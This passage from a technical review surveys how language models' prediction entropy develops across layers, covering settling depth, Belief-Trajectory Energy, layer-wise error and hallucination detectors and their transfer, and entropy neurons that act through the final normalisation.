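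The profiles grouped by model family. Ali and colleagues stretched them all to the same length and gave them to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each profile according to the most similar ones in its training data. It identified the family with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 and the size class with a score of 0.96, even though the paper emphasises that profiles cluster by family and not by size. Both scores come from random half-and-half splits of the data. If profiles from the same model fell into both halves, the classifier could get both labels right by matching profiles from the same model.

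When the researchers plotted entropy against relative depth (the layer number as a fraction of the total), the curves for large and small models in a family lined up. They conclude that entropy rises and falls in the same pattern in a small model as in the larger ones, but in coarser steps.

Further training can change the curve substantially within a family. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In the reinforcement-trained version, it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same contrast. The formula in this paper also omits normalisation, so the exact values are uncertain, but such a large gap between two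 models with the same architecture is hard to reconcile with the idea that each family has one characteristic curve.

Entropy profiles also varied with the task. Ali and colleagues asked six models to continue a short story, count its words or identify its main idea or subject. A nearest-neighbour classifier used the entropy profiles to tell the three tasks apart, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. Some of this separation may reflect the form of the answer, because a word count and a story continuation contain very different tokens. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, the full profile gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the last layer alone and 0.68 for the first, so the profile contained information that the final entropy did not.

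### Skipping the layers that expand or prune

To test whether expansion and pruning matter for accuracy, Ali and colleagues skipped layers in four Gemma 2 models and two Llama 3.2 models while the models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They skipped a layer by setting its contribution to the residual stream to zero. For each question, they ranked the layers by $\Delta H$ and skipped between 10% and 50% of them, choosing those with the largest rises in entropy, those with the largest falls, or a random selection.

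In the Llama models, skipping just the one layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance (25% with four options). In three of the Gemma models, skipping expansion layers also reduced accuracy more than skipping pruning layers. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern, and Ali and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning caused this.

The Llama result may have less to do with expansion than it seems. Llama's entropy rises from its low start to its plateau near the beginning of the network, so the layer with the largest rise is probably one of the first. Removing the first layer severely damages other models for reasons unrelated to the number of candidates, and a random selection of layers often won't include it. A fairer test would keep the first few layers and skip the layer with the largest rise among the rest.

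### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that transformers process text in four stages. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on a million tokens of text. When they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting the first layer, however, wrecked the predictions and left the output with very high entropy.

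Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the input embedding. They call the opening stage detokenisation, because the model seems to join word fragments and names back into units. As evidence, they show that early layers attend disproportionately to the previous five tokens. One attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token.

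The next stage, feature engineering, lasts until about the middle of the network. Earlier studies had found that facts, places and sentiment are easiest to read or manipulate in these layers. Logit-lens entropy and the KL divergence from the final distribution barely fall during this stage. Lad and colleagues conclude that the model is building up information about the text without yet turning it into a prediction.

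In the second half of the layers, the KL divergence falls steeply. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling, because many neurons seem to contribute to the prediction. Neurons that strongly raise the logits of a few particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through. They also trained classifiers on these neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used groups of neurons did better than those that used any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself.

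The last few layers form a stage called residual sharpening. Here neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the MLP blocks make their largest additions to the residual stream. Entropy usually falls in this stage, as the name suggests, but in some Pythia models it rises again at the end. Lad and colleagues suggest that the last layers are tempering overconfident predictions.

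The four stages fit the GPT curves better than the Llama ones, and Lad and colleagues tested no Llama models. The evidence for feature engineering is also weaker than it looks, because the logit lens may miss progress the model has made. With the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that some predictions appear much earlier. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Some of the early determiners will be correct by chance, since the lens tends to predict common words when it has little information. Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can overlap, and that averages over many tokens may hide different paths for different kinds of token.

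### When the leading token settles

Entropy can't show when the model arrives at its final choice, because it ignores which token is in the lead. Hu measures this with the settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same all the way to the output. If $v_\ell$ is the top token at layer $\ell$, and the layers run from 0 to $L-1$, then

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : v_k = v_{L-1} \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}, \qquad \text{settling depth} = \frac{\ell^*}{L-1}.$$

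Suppose the top tokens in a five-layer model are "a", "red", "blue", "red", "red". "Red" first leads at layer 1, but the prediction doesn't settle until layer 3, so the settling depth is 0.75.

In five of Hu's six models, more than half of the generated tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was highest in gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI reasoning model, at 85%, with a median settling depth of 0.87. It was lowest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 33%. Llama was the only base model of the six, so further training may delay settling. But it also got stuck in a loop in one long run, producing only 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048. Repeating a phrase may take fewer layers than choosing a new word, so the loop could partly explain why its tokens settled earlier.

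The token ranked first after one layer is usually not the model's final top prediction. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that when the tuned lens ranked one of the ten most common tokens first after one layer, the final top token was different about 80% of the time. For rarer tokens, the figure was close to 100%. Within a multi-token answer, later tokens reached the top rank in earlier layers. When Pythia 6.9B correctly recalled a three-token fact, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict from the ones before them. For example, once the model has produced "New", the rest of "New York City" is easier to predict.

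Hu also found that entropy fell in the middle layers, before the top token had settled. This can happen on multiple-choice questions when the model narrows its prediction to the valid answer letters before picking one. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on Pythia 6.9B, the valid letters rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the top-ranked letter then kept changing. If all the probability were spread evenly over four letters, the entropy would be only 1.386 nats, even though the model had not picked an answer.

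### Measuring the path with Belief-Trajectory Energy

Settling depth records only the last change of leader. It misses earlier changes, and it takes no account of how much probability moved. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Trajectory Energy*, measure every step instead. They read a distribution from each layer with the normalised logit lens and compute the JSD between neighbouring layers:

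$$\mathrm{BTE}_\ell = \mathrm{JSD}(p_\ell, p_{\ell+1}).$$

Averaging each layer-to-layer step over all the tokens in a text shows where in the network the prediction changes most. In early layers, some of that change may come from the lens, because the coordinates of the residual stream shift between layers.

For small steps, this measure has a simple link to the logits. Suppose a layer adds $\delta_i$ to the logit of each token $i$, moving the distribution from $p$ to $q$. Then

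$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) \approx \tfrac18\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\sim p}[\delta_i] = \tfrac18\sum_i p_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i\delta_i.$$

The proof starts from the changes in probability, $\varepsilon_i = q_i - p_i$. These sum to zero, so the first-order terms in the JSD cancel, leaving $\tfrac18\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2/p_i$. For a small change in the logits, the softmax gives $\varepsilon_i \approx p_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)$, and substituting this gives the variance.

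Adding the same amount to every logit therefore contributes nothing, and changing the logits of very unlikely tokens contributes almost nothing. If the token probabilities are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), adding 0.2 to the top logit is a change with variance $0.2^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.0084$, so the formula gives a step of 0.00105 nats (the exact JSD is 0.00101). The same addition gives a step of only 0.00015 nats when the probabilities are (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Steps will tend to shrink as a model becomes more confident, even if its layers keep changing the logits by the same amount.

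A path can be long even when the net change is small, because a later layer can reverse an earlier layer's change. The table compares three paths between the distributions $P$ = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and $Q$ = (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), one of which passes through their average, $M$ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1).

| Path | Entropy at each point (nats) | Sum of the JSD steps | JSD from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
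| $P \to Q$ | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| $P \to Q \to P$ | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 | 0.506 | 0 |
| $P \to M \to Q$ | 0.94, 1.19, 0.94 | 0.138 | 0.253 |

On the path that returns to $P$, the leading token changes twice. Entropy stays flat and the start and end distributions are identical, so these changes are visible only in the individual steps.

The path through $M$ has a smaller total than the direct one, although it starts and ends in the same places. This is because JSD behaves like a squared distance, and splitting a move into smaller steps reduces the sum of the squares. Its square root is a true distance and obeys the triangle inequality. From this, Ying and colleagues derive a lower bound for a path with $L$ steps:

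$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\mathrm{JSD}(p_\ell,p_{\ell+1}) \;\ge\; \frac1L\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_0,p_L).$$

Because of the factor $1/L$, a model with many layers could make the same overall change with a much smaller total, so totals from models of different depths are not directly comparable.

Most of the entropy change in the middle layers seems to develop during training. Ying and colleagues measured it at successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, as it processed solutions to maths problems. The average step in the middle layers was 0.013 nats in the randomly initialised network and 0.093 nats after training on 4 trillion tokens. When the researchers disrupted the text of the solutions, steps in the central layers of Llama 3.1 8B tended to shrink, while those in the last layers grew substantially. Because a total over all the layers would mix these opposite effects, Ying and colleagues average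 only the central quarter of the steps when they estimate how difficult a text is for a model.

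## Do uncertain predictions follow a different path through the layers?

When a model is unsure of an answer, its prediction might settle in a later layer or change more often between layers. If so, this trajectory could help detect errors that output confidence misses. The evidence is mixed. One study found that right and wrong answers take nearly the same path, while several others report high scores for error detectors built on trajectories. Part of the conflict comes from comparing average trajectories with the results of trained classifiers. Some of the detectors' success also comes from the last layer or from cues in the text.

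### Right and wrong answers settle at similar layers

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested five open-weight Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets (12 according to the conference abstract). At each layer, they used a softmax to convert the tuned lens's scores for the answer letters alone into probabilities. They averaged the probability of the model's final choice separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong, using wrong answers as a proxy for uncertain ones.

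Average confidence jumped at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, but it levelled off lower for wrong ones. The averages would have risen gradually if confidence had settled at widely scattered depths for individual questions, so it probably settles at around the same depth for most of them.

Kim and colleagues measured commitment by prediction depth, which is essentially the settling layer described earlier. For each model and test set, they correlated prediction depth with whether the model's answers were wrong, treating versions with and without a supporting passage separately. According to the paper's text, 80% of the correlations are below 0.3 and 97% are above zero, but its table shows 58 of 85 (68%) below 0.3 and 81 (95%) above zero. By either count, wrong answers tend to settle slightly later than correct ones.

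The effect varied a lot. In Mistral 7B, the correlation was 0.48 on science questions from SciQ and -0.17 on yes/no questions from BoolQ. In the base Llama 3 8B, the SciQ correlation was also 0.48, but it dropped to 0.22 when the prompt included a supporting passage.

In two of the smaller models, the gap in depth between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model was more accurate, and a third came close to significance (p = 0.06). Kim and colleagues suggest that more competent models may learn to process uncertain questions differently. But the trend is weak evidence about what happens as models improve, because it compares datasets within a model and was not significant in the two largest models.

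Wrong answers are also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. A model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong, and both cases make the right and wrong answers look more alike. Grouping the questions by output entropy would test the effect of uncertainty more directly.

### What the earlier layers add to the last one

An older result seems to favour trajectories. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) tested the largest GPT-2 on completing 330 English idioms. At each layer, the logit lens was used to compute the negative log-likelihood of the token the model finally chose. This value was clearly lower for correct completions and predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.92.

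That score, however, comes from the last layer alone, where the negative log-likelihood of the chosen token is its output probability on another scale. The averages of 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for wrong ones correspond to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15. The result therefore shows that ordinary output confidence separates correct from wrong idiom completions well, but not whether the path through the layers adds any information. When Brothers and colleagues tracked the idiom's true last word instead, the typical layer raised its probability whether or not the model finally chose it.

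*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, compared a trajectory score with output confidence. It applied the logit lens to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 32,453 tokens of news, scientific abstracts, stories and social media posts. The score combines how steadily a token rises in the ranking, how early it enters the top 100 and how many layers it spends in the top ten. Its AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the softmax probability.

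The comparison is unfair to softmax because LayerLens follows the correct next token, so its score can't be computed without knowing the answer. A correct token that spends many layers in the top ten is also more likely to be ranked first at the final layer. Rathi fitted the score's weights on the full corpus, so the evaluation has no separate test data. The trajectory score's lead of 0.037 is small given these advantages. It did much worse than softmax (0.601 against 0.837) on predictions with a softmax probability between 0.4 and 0.6, where another measure of confidence would be most useful. Following the model's own top token would be a fairer test.

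The strongest results come from *TriLens*, which uses a small neural network to separate correct answers from false ones based on the attention, MLP and residual-stream entropies at every layer. On four question-answering datasets and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.74 for output entropy averaged over the text.

The paper's other results allow a stricter comparison. The last layer was the most informative single layer for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on two of the datasets. The table compares the AUROC of entropy at that layer with the scores of linear classifiers that used every layer.

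| Model and dataset | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, all layers | Attention, MLP and residual stream, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Adding the earlier layers of the residual stream improved the score by at most 0.04. Adding the attention and MLP entropies improved it by a further 0.03 to 0.08. In these cases, most of the gain over final entropy came from measuring attention and MLP separately, rather than from following the prediction through the layers. A neural network using the residual stream scored higher than a linear classifier (0.89 for Qwen on HotpotQA), so some of the signal may lie in how the layers combine.

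The position in the text where entropy is measured also matters. For Llama on TriviaQA, output entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 when averaged over the text and 0.83 at the position TriLens used. Choosing the right position made far more difference here than adding the earlier layers. Using the JSD between each layer's distribution and the final one alongside the entropies changed the AUROC by less than 0.001 on average.

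*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trains a classifier on how a model's internal activations change from one step of a written solution to the next. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the classifier predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.85, well above classifiers based on output entropy and top-token probability or on the number of steps. This is better evidence that a path can add information to output confidence, but this path follows steps in the text rather than layers. The classifier also uses full activations, which contain much more information than entropy does.

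### How similar averages can hide a usable signal

Two groups of entropy trajectories can have the same average at every layer and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose the entropies at two layers are (1, 1) or (3, 3) nats for right answers and (1, 3) or (3, 1) for wrong ones, with both pairs equally common in each group. Both groups then average 2 nats at each layer. The entropy at either layer alone can't separate them, but a classifier that checks whether the two values match will always be right.

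A milder version of this can occur in real data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, measured attention entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, in Qwen2.5-7B. Its variability over the course of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones, though its average level often didn't. The same problem with averages applies to uncertainty about the next token, which is a different quantity from attention entropy.

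The weak correlations that Kim and colleagues found also leave room for a modest detector. Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common and that prediction depth has a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. A correlation of $r$ between depth and being wrong then implies

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A correlation of 0.3 gives an AUROC of about 0.67, and 0.48 gives 0.78. Real depths are whole numbers of layers and need not be normally distributed, so these values are only a rough guide. Still, a correlation that sounds weak can correspond to an AUROC that a detection paper would report as a positive result.

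The tasks differ too. A model may choose among a few answer letters at a fairly fixed depth, while the depth at which it recalls a name or a date may vary with the question. In the TriLens results, the most informative layer varied widely between datasets, even within one model, which suggests that the task matters.

The choice of lens could also contribute to the disagreement. Training pushes the tuned lens to match the final output from every layer, which might make differences in how predictions develop look smaller. The logit lens could create false differences if its errors vary with the kind of answer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses features from both lenses, including entropy at each layer, to predict whether an answer is correct. Running Kim and colleagues' comparison with both lenses on the same questions would show how much of their result depends on the tuned lens.

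### Signs of error or features of the text

A classifier trained to detect errors may instead learn some other difference between the right and wrong examples. In the TriLens tests on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the most informative single layer was the second for HaluEval and the third for SQuAD2. The model has done little processing by then, and lens readings are least reliable this early. Readings from these layers are more likely to reflect the wording or length of the text than a failed attempt to recall the answer.

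HaluEval is especially vulnerable to this problem because it supplies both the correct and the false answers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a simple measure of word overlap between false and reference answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on it without using a language model. Their detector, DRIFT, uses the differences between a model's internal vectors at several upper layers. It scored 0.96 on the supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Both answers appeared in the prompt in their setup, which may make the problem worse than it was for TriLens. Even so, high scores on HaluEval are weak evidence that a detector would catch a model's own mistakes.

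DRIFT worked on HaluBench, a dataset of freely written answers, with an average AUROC of 0.879 across 12 open-weight models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. But a classifier that used a single layer also scored 0.879, and one that used the vectors from several layers without taking differences scored 0.883, so measuring how the vectors changed between layers did not improve the score. On RAGTruth, where models answer from documents they are given, DRIFT and most of the other 21 methods performed close to chance.

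TriLens transferred fairly well between datasets. When its classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.907 when it was tested on the dataset it was trained on. All 12 transfers scored above 0.79. However, all four datasets contain short questions and answers and may share some cues.

Other detectors based on internal activations have transferred much less well:

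- DRIFT, trained on HaluBench, scored only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used.
- *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports substantial drops for every method it moved between datasets, and suggests that the detectors rely on cues specific to a task or dataset.
- *CHORD* (2026) moved three detectors between Llama, Qwen and Ministral models of about 8 billion parameters, and their performance fell to near chance.

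The TriLens paper tests transfer between datasets but not between models. The number of entropies depends on the number of layers, so a classifier trained on one model would usually need adjustment before it could run on another.

A detector may also learn which questions are hard. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) tests for this by sampling several solutions to the same question and checking whether a classifier ranks the correct ones above the wrong ones. The classifier did much worse on this test than on the usual one, which compares solutions to different questions. Knowing that a question is hard is useful for deciding when to distrust a model, but it doesn't show that a particular solution is wrong.

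How well entropy detects harmful prompts also depends on the model and, in some models, on the layer. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measured whether logit-lens entropy at a fixed layer tends to rise or fall from one token of a prompt to the next. About 69% of the way through the network, this trend separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.94 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.76 in Gemma 7B. At the final layer, the AUROC was nearly the same in Qwen (0.93) but fell to 0.57 in Gemma.

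The separation disappeared when Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones that resembled harmful requests. The average AUROC fell to between 0.35 and 0.44, worse than chance. They conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They leave comparisons with simpler measures, such as prompt length, to future work.

### Belief-Trajectory Energy as a measure of difficulty

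A score that needs no training can't learn the quirks of a dataset, although those quirks can still affect it. Ying and colleagues tested one such score, Belief-Trajectory Energy, which is the JSD between the predictions of neighbouring layers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B problems with their official solutions, averaged the score over the solution tokens, and computed the rank correlation between this average and each problem's difficulty level. The four benchmarks cover competition maths (MATH-500), logical proofs (ProofWriter) and spatial reasoning (StepGame and SpaRTUN).

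| Benchmark | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| ProofWriter | 0.27 | 0.33 | -0.45 | -0.18 |
| StepGame | 0.59 | 0.65 | -0.91 | -0.15 |
| SpaRTUN | 0.11 | 0.66 | -0.33 | 0.07 |

In the middle layers, the correlations were 0.33 to 0.66, so predictions changed more on harder problems. In the late layers, the relationship reversed on three of the four benchmarks, so the main result depends heavily on the choice of layers. Ying and colleagues based that choice on the experiment with disrupted solutions described earlier, which makes it less likely that they picked the layers because they had the best correlations.

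Most of the signal on two of the benchmarks came from the solutions. With only the problem statement, the correlation was about zero on ProofWriter (-0.01) and SpaRTUN (0.08), though it was 0.36 on MATH-500. The score might therefore reflect how people write solutions to hard problems. To check, the researchers had GPT-5.5 rewrite 150 solutions from three maths benchmarks under the same instructions. The correlation with the benchmarks' order of difficulty rose from 0.44 to 0.75, so differences in writing style don't explain that correlation.

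The difficulty labels describe the problems, but a model reading a correct solution to a hard problem isn't necessarily uncertain. The tests also compare groups of layers with one another but not with output entropy, so they don't show whether the middle layers provide any information beyond output entropy.

The ordering also depends on the model. In three of the five models, scores were lower for MATH-500 than for the much easier GSM8K. Ying and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on more competition maths, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on solutions to MATH problems. Its score fell by 22% on MATH-500 and 17% on GSM8K, which reversed the order of the two benchmarks. A low score may therefore mean that a text is easy or that the model was trained on a lot of similar text. In some models, the score is barely related to difficulty. For OLMo-2-7B, its correlation with MATH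 difficulty was only 0.03 after training on 4 trillion tokens.

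## Which parts of the network raise or lower final confidence?

Entropy trajectories show at which layers confidence changes, but not which components change it. The best understood are a few neurons in the last layer, which can make a prediction less confident while barely affecting which token ranks first. They act through the final normalisation and respond to signals from earlier layers. Other experiments have changed confidence by altering the residual stream well before the last layer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters.

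### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP block. It computes a single number, its activation, and the block adds the neuron's fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found last-layer neurons with unusually long output vectors that hardly favoured any token over another. This was puzzling because weight decay should have shrunk these vectors unless they were useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" affect the output.

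To find them, the researchers compare a neuron's output vector $w$ with each token's row $u_i$ of the unembedding matrix:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_i\bigl[\cos(w, u_i)\bigr].$$

A value near zero means the neuron adds roughly the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Entropy neurons combine a low value with a long output vector, but there is no natural cut-off. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), the original work on GPT-2 picked the six neurons with the lowest variance. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) takes the quarter of neurons with the longest vectors and keeps the ten of those with the lowest variance.

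Entropy neurons have so little direct effect because they write almost entirely into directions that barely change the unembedding's output. Stolfo and colleagues split GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream into perpendicular directions and measured how strongly the unembedding responds to each. The response is nearly zero for about a dozen of them, which together form an effective null space.

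Writing there still makes the residual-stream vector longer, and the final normalisation divides by that length. Suppose the vector is $h$ and a neuron adds $r$, which lies in the null space and is perpendicular to $h$. Leaving out constants, the logit of token $i$ is then

$$z_i \propto \frac{u_i \cdot (h + r)}{\lVert h + r\rVert} \approx \frac{u_i \cdot h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2}}.$$

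The addition barely changes the numerator but increases the denominator, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. The table shows the effect on a three-token vocabulary with logits (4, 2, 0).

| Length of the addition, relative to $h$ | Logits | Probability of the top token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | (3.58, 1.79, 0) | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 1 | (2.83, 1.41, 0) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
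| 1.73 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but in the last row the vector is twice its original length, the logits have halved and the entropy has nearly doubled. A neuron can also make the prediction more confident by writing against a component that the vector already has in the null space, which shortens the vector.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which differs slightly from the RMSNorm described earlier. It also subtracts the mean of the components, and after the division it adds a learned constant that doesn't shrink with the rest. A real entropy neuron can therefore change the ranking a little.

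### Ablating neurons with the normalisation frozen

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. They set one neuron's activation to its average value, so that it no longer responded to the text, and recorded the absolute change in the model's loss (its negative log-likelihood on the text). They did this once with the normalisation working as usual, which gives the neuron's total effect (TE). They then repeated it with the divisor frozen at its original value, which gives the direct effect (DE). The share of the effect that depends on the normalisation is

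$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}.$$

If ablating a neuron changed the loss by 0.010 with the divisor free and by 0.002 with it frozen, the share would be 80%.

The researchers ran the test on 25,600 tokens of web text with six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 Small. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons. For entropy neurons, it removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Most of the effect in those two families must therefore reach the logits directly.

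Training may explain some of the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and one trained without it. The unembedding of the dropout version responded more weakly to the directions it used least, which gives entropy neurons more scope to change the model's confidence through those directions. The researchers compared versions of only one small model and did not test whether dropout produces more entropy neurons.

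Entropy neurons seem to slightly raise the loss on many correct predictions and reduce the large loss on a few mistakes, which Stolfo and colleagues describe as hedging. When the researchers capped the activation of the strongest one in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron was active and reduced the penalty for the mistake. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B had the same pattern of effects.

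### Neurons that follow token frequency

The same paper describes a second set of last-layer neurons, which change the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues noticed that when Pythia 410M was uncertain, its output was closer to the frequency of each token in its training data, a sensible default when the model has little other information. They then looked for "token-frequency neurons", which shift each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency.

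To find them, they again ablated each neuron twice, but instead of the divisor, they held fixed the part of the logits that follows log frequency. Several neurons lost much of their effect when that part could not change. In Pythia 1B, ablating these neurons changed the distance between the output and the frequency distribution about as much as ablating entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating entropy neurons changed that distance much more.

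When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M is more active, the output moves closer to the token frequency distribution, even though the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. For example, suppose three tokens have frequencies of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model gives them probabilities of (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Subtracting half of each token's log frequency from its logit changes the probabilities to about (0.71, 0.19, 0.11). The KL divergence from the frequency distribution to the output falls from 0.105 to 0.037 nats, and the entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.80 nats.

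Unlike an entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron can easily change the ranking when a rare token and a common one have similar probabilities. Either kind of neuron can raise entropy at the last layer. Checking whether the logits shrank together or shifted according to token frequency would help distinguish the two effects.

### Confidence when text repeats

Repeated text makes a good test because the next token becomes easy to predict. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each twice in a row. Loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

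When the researchers capped neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Entropy was already low by then, so the drop in nats may have been modest. Capping two of the other neurons slightly raised entropy, so not all entropy neurons lower confidence. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, capping neuron 2378 reduced entropy by up to 20%.

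Another neuron, 2870, was strongly active only for the first few tokens of a repetition. This is useful because a short match is weak evidence that the text will continue as before. For instance, if a text has already mentioned "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." might introduce someone else.

The signal that drives neuron 2378 comes from much earlier in the network. Stolfo and colleagues disabled one induction head in layer 5 by making it attend only to the first token, and the neuron's average activation dropped from about 9 to 4. Disabling two more induction heads brought the activation close to its level during the first copy of the text. But when they replaced the layer 5 head's output with its average output during repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. So the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general sign that text is repeating, and less to the particular token the head is copying.

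That sign alone is not enough. Adding the same average output during the first copy had little effect on the neurons, and most of the direct input to neuron 2378 came from later blocks. The last layer makes the adjustment, but components from layer 5 onwards help determine when.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should stop working in a model that has none. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from all four sizes of pretrained GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went. As a control, they fine-tuned copies that kept LayerNorm for the same number of steps. On a filtered text sample, the models without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best model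 of the same size.

In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons were the strongest entropy neurons in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. In all three models, they had long output vectors and wrote mostly into the null space. Ablating all three neurons lowered entropy by just over 3% in the original and by less in the control, but had no measurable effect in the model without LayerNorm.

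Much of this result follows from the algebra, because adding a vector that the unembedding ignores can't change the logits if the divisor is constant. But the test would have failed if the neurons had a substantial direct effect, so passing it is good evidence for the mechanism in GPT-2. The test is less informative about Pythia and Gemma, where the direct effect seems to be larger.

The test also doesn't show how much of a model's confidence these neurons control. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium lowered its average entropy by about 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, while ablating three neurons lowered it by only 3%. Removing LayerNorm also raised expected calibration error from 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020). Baroni and colleagues conclude that something besides these neurons must contribute. In GPT-2 Small,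 ablating the three neurons in the control model brought its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats.

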